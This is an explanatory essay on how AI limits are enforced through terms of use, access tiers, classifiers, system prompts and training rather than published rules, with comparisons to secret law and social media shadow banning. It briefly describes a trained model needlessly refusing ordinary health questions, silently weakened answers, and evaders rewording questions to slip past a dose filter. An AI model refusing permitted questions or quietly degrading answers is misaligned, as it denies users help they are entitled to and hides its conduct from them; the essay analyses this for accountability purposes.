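# When the rules for AI are enforced by infrastructure instead of written policy

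## What does it mean to govern AI through infrastructure instead of written rules?

Companies and governments limit what AI systems do by writing rules and by building limits into the systems. A written rule states a limit in a text that people outside the organisation could in principle read, such as a clause in a chatbot's terms of use. Infrastructure enforces a limit through code, access, training or hardware, so that nobody has to choose to obey it. Companies often use both for the same limit, but they can use either without the other.

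Suppose a company wants to apply the rule "do not give medicine doses" to its chatbot, and a parent asks the chatbot how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 15 kilos.

The chatbot runs on a model, a program that takes in text and computes a reply. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, set by training on examples. The company that makes the model, its provider, usually keeps the weights on its own machines. Users reach the model through an app or a website, and other software sends it requests through an interface called an API. A pharmacy chain that builds its own assistant on the API is a deployer. The provider or the deployer can apply the dose rule at several places between the parent's question and the answer, and each of these places is called a layer.

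### The dose rule, layer by layer

The simplest place for the rule is a clause in the terms of use. Anyone can read the clause and the company can rewrite it, but it depends on people to work, either users who comply or staff who notice a breach and act on it afterwards. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, contains a real clause close to the invented one. It forbids customers to build or offer tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" without a suitable role for a licensed professional. Customers who break the rules may lose access, and they can appeal. OpenAI also grants some partners exceptions case by case.

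A clause like this doesn't change the model's answers. In late October 2025, after OpenAI had revised its policies, people on LinkedIn claimed that ChatGPT could no longer give medical or legal advice. The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* that OpenAI called this false, that the model behaved as before, and that earlier versions of the policies already had a line about advice that requires a license. A lawyer interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* saw the clause as a way to shift responsibility to users. On that reading, the clause is meant to protect OpenAI in a later lawsuit, and the model may well still give the parent the dose.

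The company could instead tie the rule to accounts. Its software would check the account before a dose question reached the model, and would let the question through only if the company had verified the user as a doctor or pharmacist. This check is part of the access layer, which consists of the accounts, identity checks, tiers, filters and routing between a user and a model. The parent may find the tiers on a pricing page, or may notice only that a function is missing. The company's staff can move the line between tiers by changing a setting. A company can also set rules by age instead of profession. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes extra safeguards for users under 18.

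A filter can work without knowing who is asking. It can use a classifier, a separate model that sorts requests or answers into categories and can trigger a restriction. Here the classifier would score each message by how likely it is to ask for a dose. Above some threshold, the system would block the message or hand it to a different, usually weaker, model, an arrangement known as a fallback. Users normally can't see the classifier or the threshold, and a few engineers can change both without changing the terms. The rule in force also becomes, say, "nothing that scores above 0.8", which differs a little from "no medicine doses" in unusual cases. The filter may stop a historian who asks how much quinine colonial armies issued, and miss a parent who writes "how many of the pink ones".

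The provider or the deployer can also write the rule into a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message to steer the model. A line in it might read: "Never state a dose. Send the user to a pharmacist." How well the line works depends on how well training has taught the model to follow such text. Several parties may write instructions at once. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) describe a stack in which the provider's rules outrank the deployer's and the deployer's outrank the user's, while the parties lack a full view of one another's constraints. The pharmacy chain could therefore try to permit doses, fail, and not learn why. Neumann and colleagues write that most providers keep their system prompts confidential and can rewrite them at short notice. Their review of 287 papers also found contradictory claims about what such instructions achieve,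 so even someone who has read the line cannot be sure how the model will answer.

Finally, the provider can train the rule into the model. Its engineers give the model many dose questions and reward replies that decline. Training adjusts the weights until the model is likely to decline, and the limit then needs no filter or instruction. The weights are numbers, so staff who inspect them won't find a written rule about medicine. To change the rule, they would ordinarily retrain the model. If the provider has released the weights for download, outsiders with the skill and hardware can retrain it too.

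Training also makes a model likely to respect a limit but does not guarantee that it will. OpenAI says its models depart from its written rules because training can lag behind the rules, cannot cover every situation, and can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts them. The Knight First Amendment Institute, in an essay on managing AI risk, adds that long conversations can weaken safety training.

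Providers can use all these layers together. OpenAI points out that the system its users meet includes monitoring, policy enforcement and other layers besides the model. A refusal can look much the same whichever layer produced it, so the parent may struggle to tell why the dose question was refused. *Regulation by Software*, by the legal scholar James Grimmelmann (2005), describes this problem in ordinary programs. A person who gets a "not found" error may have mistyped the address, lost the connection or asked for a page that no longer exists, and cannot easily tell which, or who is responsible. The parent's refusal could have come from a threshold set by an engineer, a prompt written by an employee of the pharmacy chain, or a training run that ended months ago.

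Chips are also a layer, but they allow only coarse control. Training a large model, or running it for millions of people, takes many specialised processors, and whoever controls them can limit who computes, where and how much. A government can do this through sales rules, which it can amend, and a manufacturer can do it through hardware design, which few buyers can inspect. Neither can use chips to control how a model answers the paracetamol question, because a chip only adds and multiplies numbers, and it does the same kind of arithmetic for a dose as for a soup recipe. Even if a chip ran only approved models, the people who trained and approved those models would still decide the dose rule.

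### Four states of a rule

Rules at the same layer can differ in how much the public can know about them. One company may post its system prompt online while another keeps the same sentence secret. Public knowledge of a rule depends on whether it exists as text and who can read it.

| State of the rule | What it looks like for medicine doses | How an outsider could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Published | A clause in the terms that users accept | By reading the terms |
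| Published where few will look | A sentence deep in developer documentation or a long technical report | By reading, given some reason to look there |
| Written but kept inside | A confidential system prompt, or the guidelines by which staff label examples for a classifier | From a leak, a court order or an official demand, or by inference from the answers |
| Never written down | A model that declines dose questions although no document mentions doses | Only from the model's behaviour |

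Publishing rules, even in an obscure place, is more useful than it may seem. OpenAI's clause on licensed advice is a small example. The 2025 wording, as Bloomberg Government quoted it, ruled out using the services for the "provision" of such advice. The 2026 wording rules out building or offering tools that provide it to others, so it seems not to cover a parent asking about her own child. OpenAI's only changelog entry since then lists changes on model training, children and teenagers, high-stakes uses, national security and companies that resell access. It doesn't mention licensed advice, but both wordings have been public, so a reader can find the change by comparing them.

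OpenAI says its Model Spec is not a complete account of "every internal policy distinction", so a reader who finds nothing there about doses cannot conclude that OpenAI has no rule on them.

Some rules are unwritten, and arguably are not rules at all. Suppose that trainers reward caution in answers about health without thinking of doses, and the finished model declines to state how much vitamin D an adult needs. Users run into this limit even though no one chose it or had a reason for it. Unwritten rules can also be deliberate, as when a manager asks for a stricter filter in a meeting and leaves no written record. OpenAI says that one purpose of its Model Spec is to help people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. Where no text covers the behaviour, outsiders cannot tell, and the company's own staff may struggle to.

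Publishing a rule is separate from telling the parent when it has been applied. A company may publish the dose rule in its terms but send dose questions to a fallback without notice, so that the parent takes a vague reply for the best the system can do. Another company may publish nothing but show a plain message every time its filter stops a question. Silent enforcement means applying a restriction without telling the person it affects, and it can happen in any of the four states. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hid a safeguard this way in Claude Fable 5. A notice helps one person at one moment, while publishing the rule allows people who have never asked about a dose to judge it and object to it.

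### From "Lex Informatica" to trained models

Legal scholars worked out much of this before today's chatbots existed. In *Lex Informatica*, Reidenberg (1998) argued that technical capabilities and design choices, as well as governments, impose rules on the people who use a network. He thought policymakers had to understand and encourage such technical rules.

Lawrence Lessig made the idea famous a year later with his book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* and the phrase "code is law". In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) named four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the physical world, including what people have built. A law against burglary threatens punishment afterwards, whereas a lock stops the burglar at the door. Lessig classed software as architecture, like the lock, because it makes some behaviour possible and other behaviour impossible.

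Lessig also insisted that somebody always decides what the software will permit. "People choose how the code does these things," he wrote in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*. One of his examples was RealJukebox, a music program that searched hard disks and reported back to its maker without telling the users. In *The Code Is the Law*, Lessig (1999) observed that closed code hides its systems of control in a way that open code cannot, and he asked its makers to publish their regulations.

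Grimmelmann agreed that code regulates but denied that it is just another kind of architecture. Like a lock, software is automated and immediate. Once the programmer has finished, it applies its rules without further human involvement, and it prevents the forbidden act instead of punishing it later. Unlike a lock, it is also plastic: programmers can build, and later change, almost any rule they can state precisely, including rules too specific to build into a speed bump. His example was a virtual soda machine that empties itself for a customer who inserts a dime within a certain five minutes of the night and presses the cola button three times in quick succession.

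This precision has drawbacks for the people subject to it. They see only individual decisions to allow or forbid something, and Grimmelmann warned that they may have no reasonable way to work out where the line is. A program also can't take into account a fact that its programmer did not provide for. A fixed filter, unlike a judge, could not consider a nurse's explanation of why she needs the dose tonight.

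The nurse can explain herself to a chatbot, and the explanation may alter the reply. That makes a language model's trained rule looser than the rigid rules of 2005, and probably harder to predict. The larger change is that nobody writes the instruction that makes a trained model decline to give a dose. Grimmelmann had already concluded that a program's rule need not have a version that a person could put into words, because the chess computer Deep Blue chose moves that its programmers could not explain. But those programmers had still written Deep Blue's instructions.

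In *When code isn't law*, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) see this as a break with earlier technologies. They argue that the behaviour of systems built with deep learning, the method behind today's language models, emerges unpredictably from training rather than from intentional design, so regulators cannot directly audit these systems against a regulation. Lessig's remedy is also much less effective here. Even if a provider publishes the weights that produce the refusal, a reader will find no line in them about medicine. For most people, the practical way to find the rule is to ask the model about doses many times, in many wordings, and record the answers.

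## Why should rules be public, and when may they be secret?

A parent who questions a chatbot dozens of times may work out its rule on medicine doses, but nobody has to defend that rule to her. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, such as a minister or public agency, has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, such as a parliament, court or journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. These can be informal, such as having to answer in front of television cameras, and can come from someone other than the forum. For example, audit offices usually can't enforce their own findings, but a parliament that reads them can put pressure on the minister.

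By this definition, a company doesn't become accountable just by posting its dose rule online. Anyone can read the rule, but perhaps no one can demand a reason for it or do anything about a bad one. Bovens says transparency is not enough, because it doesn't have to involve scrutiny by any particular forum. He still considers open government a very important prerequisite, since a forum can't question conduct it doesn't know about.

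A forum also has to find the right actor to hold to account. Bovens calls this the "problem of many hands". Many people add to a policy and move on, so an organisation's conduct ends up as a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". He says a forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, go to the person at the top, hold any member responsible for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. He thinks the last option is morally the fairest. For a refused dose question, it is also the least practical, because outsiders can't see what the engineer, the labeller or the pharmacy chain's employee contributed. They can treat the company as one actor, but they would still need to know whether the provider or the deployer made the rule.

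### What people lose when a rule is secret

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller invented a king, Rex, who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, which the blog post *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists. Four of them closely fit the dose rule. A provider that keeps the rule in a confidential system prompt has not announced it. If the public version mentions only "sensitive content", users can't tell whether paracetamol counts. If engineers change the filter's threshold every week, users can't rely on what worked last week. And if the terms allow dose questions that the filter blocks, the announced rule differs from the one enforced.

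Another of Rex's failures is that he never arrives at rules, so he has to decide every case ad hoc. This fairly describes a trained model that gives the dose for one wording of the question and refuses it for another.

Fuller accepted that a legislature could keep some of what it does secret. His example, according to *The Many Faces of Secrecy*, was research into a new military weapon. The essay interprets him as allowing secret enactments only in something like an emergency, and only if they don't regulate what citizens do. A dose filter limits what its users can do, so the exception would not obviously cover it.

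Governments have gone well beyond that exception. Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, cites surveillance by the US National Security Agency, terrorist watch lists and targeted killings, all of which relied on secret rules, directives or legal interpretations. The best-known case is an August 2002 memo from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Its lawyers concluded that the laws against torture did not bind officials who interrogated suspected members of Al Qaeda or the Taliban. The public did not learn of the memo until *The Washington Post* revealed it in June 2004 (Brennan Center, *The New Era of Secret Law*).

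Jack Goldsmith, who ran the office from October 2003 to June 2004, called memos from that period "deeply flawed". Marty Lederman, another lawyer who had worked there, argued that the office would not have needed two years to make corrections under public scrutiny. Common Dreams (2009) reported both judgements. Nobody can test Lederman's claim directly, but the office withdrew the memo the same year it leaked. Secrecy had hidden the rule from the people it harmed and from lawyers who could have pointed out its legal errors.

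The philosopher Christopher Kutz saw the memo as de facto legislation that officials had concealed, and he considered the concealment a moral problem in addition to the torture. Voters can't repeal a rule they have never heard of. One of the kinds of secret law Kutz identified, low-salience law, is merely obscure. *Secret Law Revisited* (Nelson, 2019) argues that this category fails to capture what was wrong in the case that prompted Kutz's work, and it separates obscurity from secrecy. That distinction seems right for AI rules too, since a journalist can't find a confidential system prompt by reading public documents more carefully.

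None of these arguments makes publicity an absolute duty. *Publicity and the Rule of Law* accepts that other reasons can outweigh the reasons for publicity. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) concedes that human rights and democratic citizenship both support a right of access to government information, but argues that appealing to a "people's right to know" fails as an argument against state secrecy. Manes finds principles both for and against secret rules, and offers a way to judge them case by case.

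Most of these writers also had governments in mind. A company can't jail anyone, and a parent who dislikes one chatbot's dose rule can try another chatbot. The case for making rules public is therefore probably weaker for companies, though a parent who doesn't know about a rule can hardly look for a better one. Where a government controls the sale of chips, the arguments apply in full.

### The case for enforcing rules by code

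People ignore written rules, a weakness that defenders of such rules tend to overlook. Staff who enforce a clause against dose advice may also be more lenient with a large hospital than with a student. A filter applies the same test to both, and the company can have it record every decision, which busy reviewers will not do reliably.

In *Technological Due Process*, the legal scholar Citron (2008) studied the same argument in government, where supporters of automated benefits systems said that computers interpret a rule the same way in every case. She accepts much of the argument, and thinks well-built automation is better than human discretion where consistency matters more than judgement about the particular case, and where human prejudice is a bigger risk than misplaced trust in the computer. The gain could be large by Fuller's standard, because no official is left who might quietly depart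 from the announced rule.

The programmers have to put the announced rule into the code, though, and in Colorado they often didn't. Citron found that they built more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that appear in neither federal nor state law. Another excluded phone bills from the expenses counted when households applied for food stamps. Others gave food stamps to students who worked too few hours to qualify. The system applied its rules consistently, and made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions in this period.

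Colorado's staff reviewed the computer's decisions before finalising them, but this helped less than one would hope. Citron cites research showing that people tend to trust automated answers and stop looking for evidence against them, even when they suspect a malfunction. Staff who saw the errors entered fictitious data to get round them. Newspapers reported the cancer rule in 2005, but it stayed in the system until 2007. Officials spent serious money on finding and fixing the bad rules only after the failure had become enormous and people had sued. This fits Bovens's definition well, because it took lawsuits to bring consequences after the newspapers had informed the public.

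Colorado was an extreme case, as Citron says herself. She worries more about systems with smaller distortions, because nobody may ever notice them.

The promise of logs also went unmet in Colorado and Texas, which both ran benefits systems without an audit trail, so nobody could look up which facts and rules had produced a decision. Colorado's system at one point asked people who wanted food stamps whether they were beggars. Citron requested the decision tables and the notes behind them but received only a list of fixes, and she could not establish whether a programmer or an official had come up with the question. She wants every automated system to record the actual rule behind each small step of a decision. She also wants agencies to test each system before launch and again whenever the policy changes, using made-up cases written by independent experts who know the right answers.

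A provider could do all this for a filter by logging, for each dose question, the score, the threshold, the classifier version and what the system did next. It could not do the same for a refusal that comes from training, because training leaves no written rule to record. A filter is also less consistent than an ordinary program, which gives every applicant with the same income the same result. Two parents who ask for the same dose in different words may get scores on different sides of the 0.8 threshold. So the case for code is strongest at the access layer and considerably weaker for limits that exist only in a model's weights.

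### The case for keeping a rule secret

Publishing a rule can make it useless against the people it targets. Suppose an email company announces that its filter blocks any message containing both "free" and "prize". Spammers will soon write "fr3e" instead, and the filter will block only legitimate senders, such as charities running raffles.

Tax offices have a similar problem. They publish the rules for what people owe, but commonly keep secret how they choose which returns to audit. If taxpayers knew that deductions above ten per cent of income triggered an audit, many would claim slightly less. An office can avoid part of the problem by picking some returns at random, since knowing about random selection doesn't help a taxpayer avoid it. But random audits waste most of their effort on honest people, so an office with few inspectors has good reason to target its audits and keep the criteria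 secret.

The argument also applies to chatbots. A poisoner who knows which phrases raise a message's score can rewrite his question about doses until it passes, even if the company wrote its rule carefully and for good reasons. Overseers sometimes need secrecy too. Citron suggests that agencies might keep the details of their tests confidential, because a contractor who knew the test cases could build in hidden workarounds that produce the right answers only for those cases.

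A company with an embarrassing rule can also claim that publishing it would help bad actors, and outsiders who can't see the rule have no way to check. One useful test is an idea of Kant's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls hypothetical publicity. Roughly, a policy passes if the people behind it could announce it without defeating it. "We block messages that contain these two words" fails, but "We filter spam, and we keep the exact criteria secret so that spammers can't avoid them" passes. So even when the details must stay hidden, the organisation can usually admit that it is hiding them and explain why.

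### One rule for the public, another for officials

Secrecy of this kind splits a rule into two versions, one for the people subject to it and another for those who enforce it. In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, Dan-Cohen (1984) argues that criminal law already contains such splits. He asks readers to imagine the public in one soundproof room and officials in another. Lawmakers send the public conduct rules, such as "do not steal", and send officials decision rules, such as what to do with a thief. The two sets of rules can differ under this condition, which he calls acoustic separation.

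His main example is duress, when somebody commits a crime because of threats. If the law excuses such people and everyone knows it, the ban deters people less. If the law never excuses them, judges must punish people for giving in to pressure that the judges themselves might not have resisted. With soundproof rooms, lawmakers could put the excuse in the judges' rules but not in the public's, and so have both deterrence and mercy.

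In real societies, the public can learn some of the rules meant for officials, but technical legal language can obscure much of their content. *Legal Theory Lexicon* (2003) describes how judges might say plainly that ignorance of the law is no excuse, then excuse some defendants who didn't know the law, using technical language that few non-lawyers would understand.

Dan-Cohen's duress example supports hidden filters less than it first appears to. A hidden filter does resemble a decision rule. The terms prohibit users from seeking harmful advice, and a setting makes the software stop whatever scores above 0.8. But in the duress case the hidden rule is more lenient than the public one, and, as he remarks, people are unlikely to complain about escaping a punishment they had expected. Filters are often stricter than the published terms, so a parent who has followed every rule she could read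 and still gets a deliberately weakened answer has reason to complain.

Dan-Cohen wrote that pointing out such cases may serve as a warning as much as an endorsement. He concluded that they are compatible with the rule of law but leave moral dilemmas. In a footnote, he also doubted that the rooms could ever be fully soundproof. Even if officials gave no reasons, people who saw enough outcomes might guess the rules behind them. Researchers and poisoners can work out a filter's rules in the same way.

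His officials also know their own rules, and in 1984 he had no reason to consider a case where they don't. But when a trained model declines to give a dose, it may be following a rule that no employee has ever read or written.

### Four things that secrecy can hide

A company that wants to keep its dose rule secret may want to hide that the rule exists, what it covers, what exactly triggers it, or that the system has just applied it to somebody. The risk of evasion is quite different in each case, so an argument for hiding the trigger does not justify hiding the rest.

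The case for hiding a rule's existence depends on enforcing it silently. A poisoner who gets a vague answer may give up, whereas a plain refusal would prompt him to look for a way round. Anthropic has also defended an invisible safeguard. Hiding rules still looks like a bad general policy, because the protection lasts only until somebody notices the pattern and talks about it, while honest users, journalists and regulators are unable to object to the rule from the start. There may be rare exceptions like Fuller's secret weapon. For example, if a company announced a filter against a newly discovered method of attack, it might tell attackers that the method works.

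Publishing the scope of a rule usually reveals little that would help someone misuse the system. If a company says that it restricts questions about medicine doses, a poisoner learns almost nothing that he wouldn't learn from one refusal. But a nurse learns that she needs another source, a historian of colonial medicine learns why her question about quinine failed, and a doctors' association can argue that the rule is too broad. The company still has to limit the detail, because a full list of the medicines the filter covers would also reveal which ones it misses.

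The case for secrecy is strongest for the trigger, which includes the word lists, the thresholds, and the examples that trained the classifier. Knowing that the threshold is 0.8 would help evaders a lot and ordinary users very little. But keeping the trigger secret only slows down a patient evader, who can send many versions of a question and see which ones get through. Secrecy can also hide a mismatch between the published scope and what the classifier does. If the company says that it restricts dose questions, but its classifier also reacts to any mention of a child's weight, nobody will discover this by reading the published scope. Colorado had the same problem, except that officials there could compare the code with public law.

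It is harder to decide whether to tell a person that the rule has just affected her. An evader learns from each notice that one wording failed and can try another. But without notice, an innocent person can't correct a mistake or even know to ask a pharmacist instead. Citron, writing about government, says that poor notice discourages people from seeking a hearing and makes the hearing less useful if they get one. Even people who find out can struggle to get a mistake corrected. In one California case, a computer matched the wrong man to a $206,000 child-support debt, and he and his lawyer needed more than two months to persuade the district attorney's office of the error.

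Citron allows one exception, for the "No Fly" system that checks air travellers against a list of suspected terrorists. National security, she says, may outweigh a traveller's right to know in advance that she is on the list. But the exception can also harm travellers who are not on the list. More than half of the tens of thousands of matches that reached the government's Terrorist Screening Center between 2003 and January 2006 were misidentifications. A chatbot can often say that a safety rule has limited its answer without saying which words triggered the rule. Someone trying to evade the rule would learn about as much from this as from an ordinary refusal.

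### Telling a few people now, or everyone later

If a trigger must stay secret from the public, the company can still show it to an auditor who is bound to keep it confidential. Citron proposes something similar for the "No Fly" program. She would exempt it from her general demand that vendors publish their source code, but would give independent advisory boards test data that includes false matches, so that the government could make the system more accurate.

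Under Bovens's definition, an auditor who reads only the documents the company picks, and who may report only to the company, receives little more than information. To act as a forum, the auditor would have to choose the test questions, compare the trigger with the published scope, and question the staff who set it. She could then publish her verdict ("the filter blocks far more than the company says") without revealing the trigger. Someone must also be able to act on the verdict, such as a regulator, a court or the company's larger customers. Unless a law obliges the company to give her access, all of this depends on the company's goodwill.

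Under this arrangement, everyone who sees the trigger can leak it, and the public has to trust an auditor whose evidence it can't see. But people already accept that kind of trust in financial audits, and the arrangement answers the main objection to secrecy, which is that outsiders can't tell whether something is kept secret out of necessity or to avoid embarrassment.

Delayed publication suits triggers that go out of date. Once a company has replaced a filter, it can publish the old word list and threshold so that researchers can check whether the filter did what the company said at the time. This works less well if the new filter closely resembles the old one. It also comes too late to help people the filter blocked, such as a parent who needed to know a medicine dose that night.

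The delay needs a fixed end, because organisations are seldom quick to publish what they have been allowed to keep secret. The Brennan Center found that at least 74 Office of Legal Counsel opinions on national security from 2002 to 2009 remained secret even after President Obama released the torture memos. Documents from a court case showed that 42 per cent of the binding agreements between the United States and other countries were unpublished. Some of these opinions and agreements may well deserve secrecy, but without a release date or an outside reader, nobody outside the government can tell which.

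### Six checks

Citron observes that American administrative law used to protect people at two moments. The public could comment when an agency made a general rule, and a person got notice and a hearing when the agency applied the rule to them. Software makes and applies the rule in a single step, so people can lose both protections. Gowder, in *The Rule of Law and Equality*, likewise says officials must give reasons when they use force on someone, but does not extend that duty to legislators who pass general laws. Useful checks therefore have to cover the application of a rule as well as its text.

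The six checks below apply at every layer, from contract terms to chips. They draw on Fuller for the rule and its administration, and on Citron and Bovens for what happens to the person the rule affects.

| Check | Question to ask | How the dose rule could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Can people outside the organisation read the rule? | It appears only in a confidential system prompt |
| Specific | Can a reader tell whether the rule covers her case? | The terms speak only of "sensitive content" |
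| Kept with a record of changes | Can a reader find last month's version and the date of the change? | Engineers lower the threshold and overwrite the old setting |
| Matched by practice | Does the system do what the text says? | The terms let pharmacists ask about doses, and the filter blocks them |
| Notified when applied | Does the person learn that the rule has affected her? | The system passes her question to a weaker model without a message |
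| Open to challenge | Can she reach somebody who has to answer and can change the result? | Her complaint gets an automatic reply and nothing else |

A secret trigger can still pass the second check. The parent has to know that the rule covers paracetamol, which she can know without seeing the number 0.8. But the less a company publishes about the trigger, the more the fourth check depends on outsiders being able to test the system.

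## What did social media moderation show about unannounced rules?

Social media companies enforced unpublished rules long before today's chatbots existed, and outsiders have had years to test those rules, leak them and sue over them.

A platform such as Facebook or X holds far more posts than anyone could read, so its software selects which ones to show. Typically it scores each post for each reader, using factors such as who wrote it and how other people reacted, and shows the highest scores first. This lets the company restrict a post without deleting it, by lowering its score, leaving it out of search results, or showing it only to people who already follow the author. The post stays on the author's profile and looks normal to her. If the company doesn't tell her about the restriction, users call it shadow banning, which is a form of silent enforcement.

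Suppose a nurse's posts usually reach about 3,000 people, but her post criticising a hospital reaches 300. The company may have lowered the post's score, the subject may have bored her followers, or the company may have changed the ranking for everyone that morning. To know which, she would need to know how many people would have seen the same post without a restriction, and only the company can estimate that. Many people who complain of shadow bans are probably mistaken, but an outsider can't easily tell which ones from their numbers.

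### Facebook's separate treatment of prominent users

A company can also use an unannounced rule to go easier on some people. Facebook's published rules appeared to apply to everyone until 2021, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents taken by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. They described a system called cross-check, which shielded prominent users from normal enforcement. Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta's Cross-Check Program* notes that outsiders already knew of such a programme but not its scale. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*, Haugen's disclosures showed that it covered millions of accounts and had allowed billions of views of posts that Facebook would otherwise have taken down.

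Facebook's owner, now called Meta, had a respectable reason for the programme. Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) describes it as a guard against removing posts that break no rule. Meta told the Oversight Board, a body it had set up to review its moderation, that it made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. The Board noted that even 99 per cent accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. When Meta's systems flagged an ordinary user's post, they usually removed it at once. If the author was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up until staff had reviewed it, and they could consider context and exceptions, which seldom happened for ordinary users' posts.

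The Oversight Board reported in December 2022 that Meta took more than five days on average to decide on a listed user's post, which stayed visible during the period when it was likely to spread fastest. Meta had clear criteria for listing business partners and government leaders, but less clear ones for journalists and civil society groups. The Board concluded that the programme served business interests more directly than the human rights commitments Meta had cited. Although cross-check existed to prevent mistakes, Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether the programme's decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

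Under cross-check, as in Dan-Cohen's duress example, officials applied a more lenient rule than the one the public had read. But this leniency hurt other people, including anyone harmed by a post during those five days. It would also have been very hard to detect from outside, because a post Meta is protecting looks the same as one its reviewers haven't reached yet.

The Board was partly a forum in Bovens's sense. It questioned Meta, passed judgement and made 32 recommendations. It asked Meta to publish its criteria for the lists and visibly mark the accounts of listed politicians and business partners. But it depended on Meta for information, and in May and June 2022 about a third of the content in cross-check could not be appealed to the Board. Meta kept the list-based part of the programme and renamed it "Secondary Sensitive Entity Review" in April 2024.

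### Testing Twitter's denial

Twitter denied shadow banning anyone. In a July 2018 blog post, it acknowledged some visibility problems but described them as bugs or issues it had already fixed. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, 2020) tested whether bugs could explain what users were seeing.

The researchers could not measure a lowered score, so they looked for three restrictions that anyone can check from another account. Under a suggestion ban, Twitter never suggests the user's name when somebody searches for her or tries to mention her. Under a search ban, the user doesn't appear in search results, even for her exact name. Under a ghost ban, other people see a note that her tweet is unavailable. A person can confirm each case by hand, so the researchers expected no false alarms. They expected to miss other kinds of restrictions, so their count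 is a minimum.

In April 2020 they ran these checks on more than 2.5 million profiles. They started from four groups: accounts drawn at random from those created before late 2015, suspected bots, famous accounts, and members of the French parliament. From each starting account, their software followed replies and retweets to the people that user had interacted with, then to those people's contacts, and so on for three steps. Around the random accounts, an average of 2.34 per cent of profiles had at least one ban, compared with 1.97 per cent around the bots, 0.74 per cent around the famous accounts and 0.50 per cent around the politicians.

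Le Merrer and colleagues turned "it is a bug" into a hypothesis by assuming that a bug strikes at random, so that every account has the same 2.34 per cent chance of a ban. Testing a group of accounts is then like drawing balls from a huge bin in which 2.34 per cent of the balls are marked. In a group of *n* accounts, the probability of finding exactly *k* bans is

C(*n*, *k*) × 0.0234^*k* × 0.9766^(*n* − *k*),

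where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* accounts out of *n*. This is the basis of a binomial test. One group contained 703 accounts, so a random bug should have hit about 16 of them. The researchers found bans on 45.4 per cent, or roughly 319 accounts, and put the probability of that at 1.26 × 10⁻³¹⁵. Many other groups also had far too many bans, or far too few.

A model from epidemiology fitted better. In it, each account starts with a 1.5 per cent chance of a ban, and each banned account then has a 9.55 per cent chance of passing its ban to each contact. In the real data, an account with a banned contact had a 9.3 per cent chance of being banned too, about four times the average.

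This is strong evidence against a bug that hits accounts at random. It's weaker evidence against bugs in general, because a spam filter that wrongly flags one language or running joke would also hit people who talk to each other. The epidemic model also doesn't prove that Twitter punished people for their contacts, since friends often behave alike and may break the same rule independently.

The researchers found hints of a deliberate policy. Nearly every account with a ghost ban, the most severe kind, also had the two milder bans, as one would expect if Twitter increased its penalties step by step. But they had only a single snapshot, so they couldn't see whether an account's penalties increased over time. They also trained a program to predict bans from public profile data. It was right 80.6 per cent of the time, compared with about half for guessing, and no single feature determined its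 predictions. The researchers could therefore reject the company's simplest explanation, but they couldn't identify the rule.

### What the Digital Services Act changed

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to tell users about restrictions on what they post. Article 14 requires a platform's terms to describe these restrictions. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, points out that the Act's definition of moderation includes measures that affect visibility, so a platform can't leave out demotion. Article 17 requires a clear and specific statement of reasons for each restriction, covering what the platform did and for how long, the facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, which law or term the post broke, and how to challenge the decision. Article 40 gives researchers a right to data from the largest platforms, and those who pass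 a vetting procedure can also get data that isn't public. Of the six checks, Article 14 covers publication, Article 17 covers notice and challenge, and Article 40 helps outsiders compare practice with the written rules.

Danny Mekić, a legal academic in Amsterdam, brought what Leerssen believes was the first case on shadow banning under Article 17. In October 2023 he posted on X, formerly Twitter, criticizing an EU proposal to scan private chats for child sexual abuse material. Other users then told him they couldn't find his account. X's software had linked his post to child sexual exploitation, and X had stopped suggesting his name, left his posts out of search results and hidden them from people who didn't follow him. Mekić said X's automated contact form showed no restriction on his account, and a second form returned an error when he tried to object to a shadow ban. In January 2024,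 after he had sued, X's lawyers wrote that the post had broken no rule but had triggered a temporary restriction, which X had since lifted.

X argued that he had kept the main functions of his account, that its terms let it withdraw any part of the paid service at any time and for any reason, and that it couldn't be expected to send such notices. In July 2024 the Court of Amsterdam (2024) rejected these arguments. It held that the clause was unfair to consumers, that X had breached its contract and Article 17, and that a platform of X's size should make more effort to inform users. It ordered X to pay Mekić $1.87 of his subscription fee and to give him a proper point of contact, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay.

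The Court of Amsterdam nevertheless refused to formally declare that X had acted unlawfully under Article 17, because Mekić now knew the reasons and had claimed no harm from the missing notice. A user who sues for an explanation may therefore receive it during the lawsuit and then lose that part of the case, and an award of $1.87 will not change how a large company behaves. Leerssen mentions a larger award, the €27,279.03 that Belgian politician Tom Vandendriessche won from Meta under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, over undisclosed restrictions.

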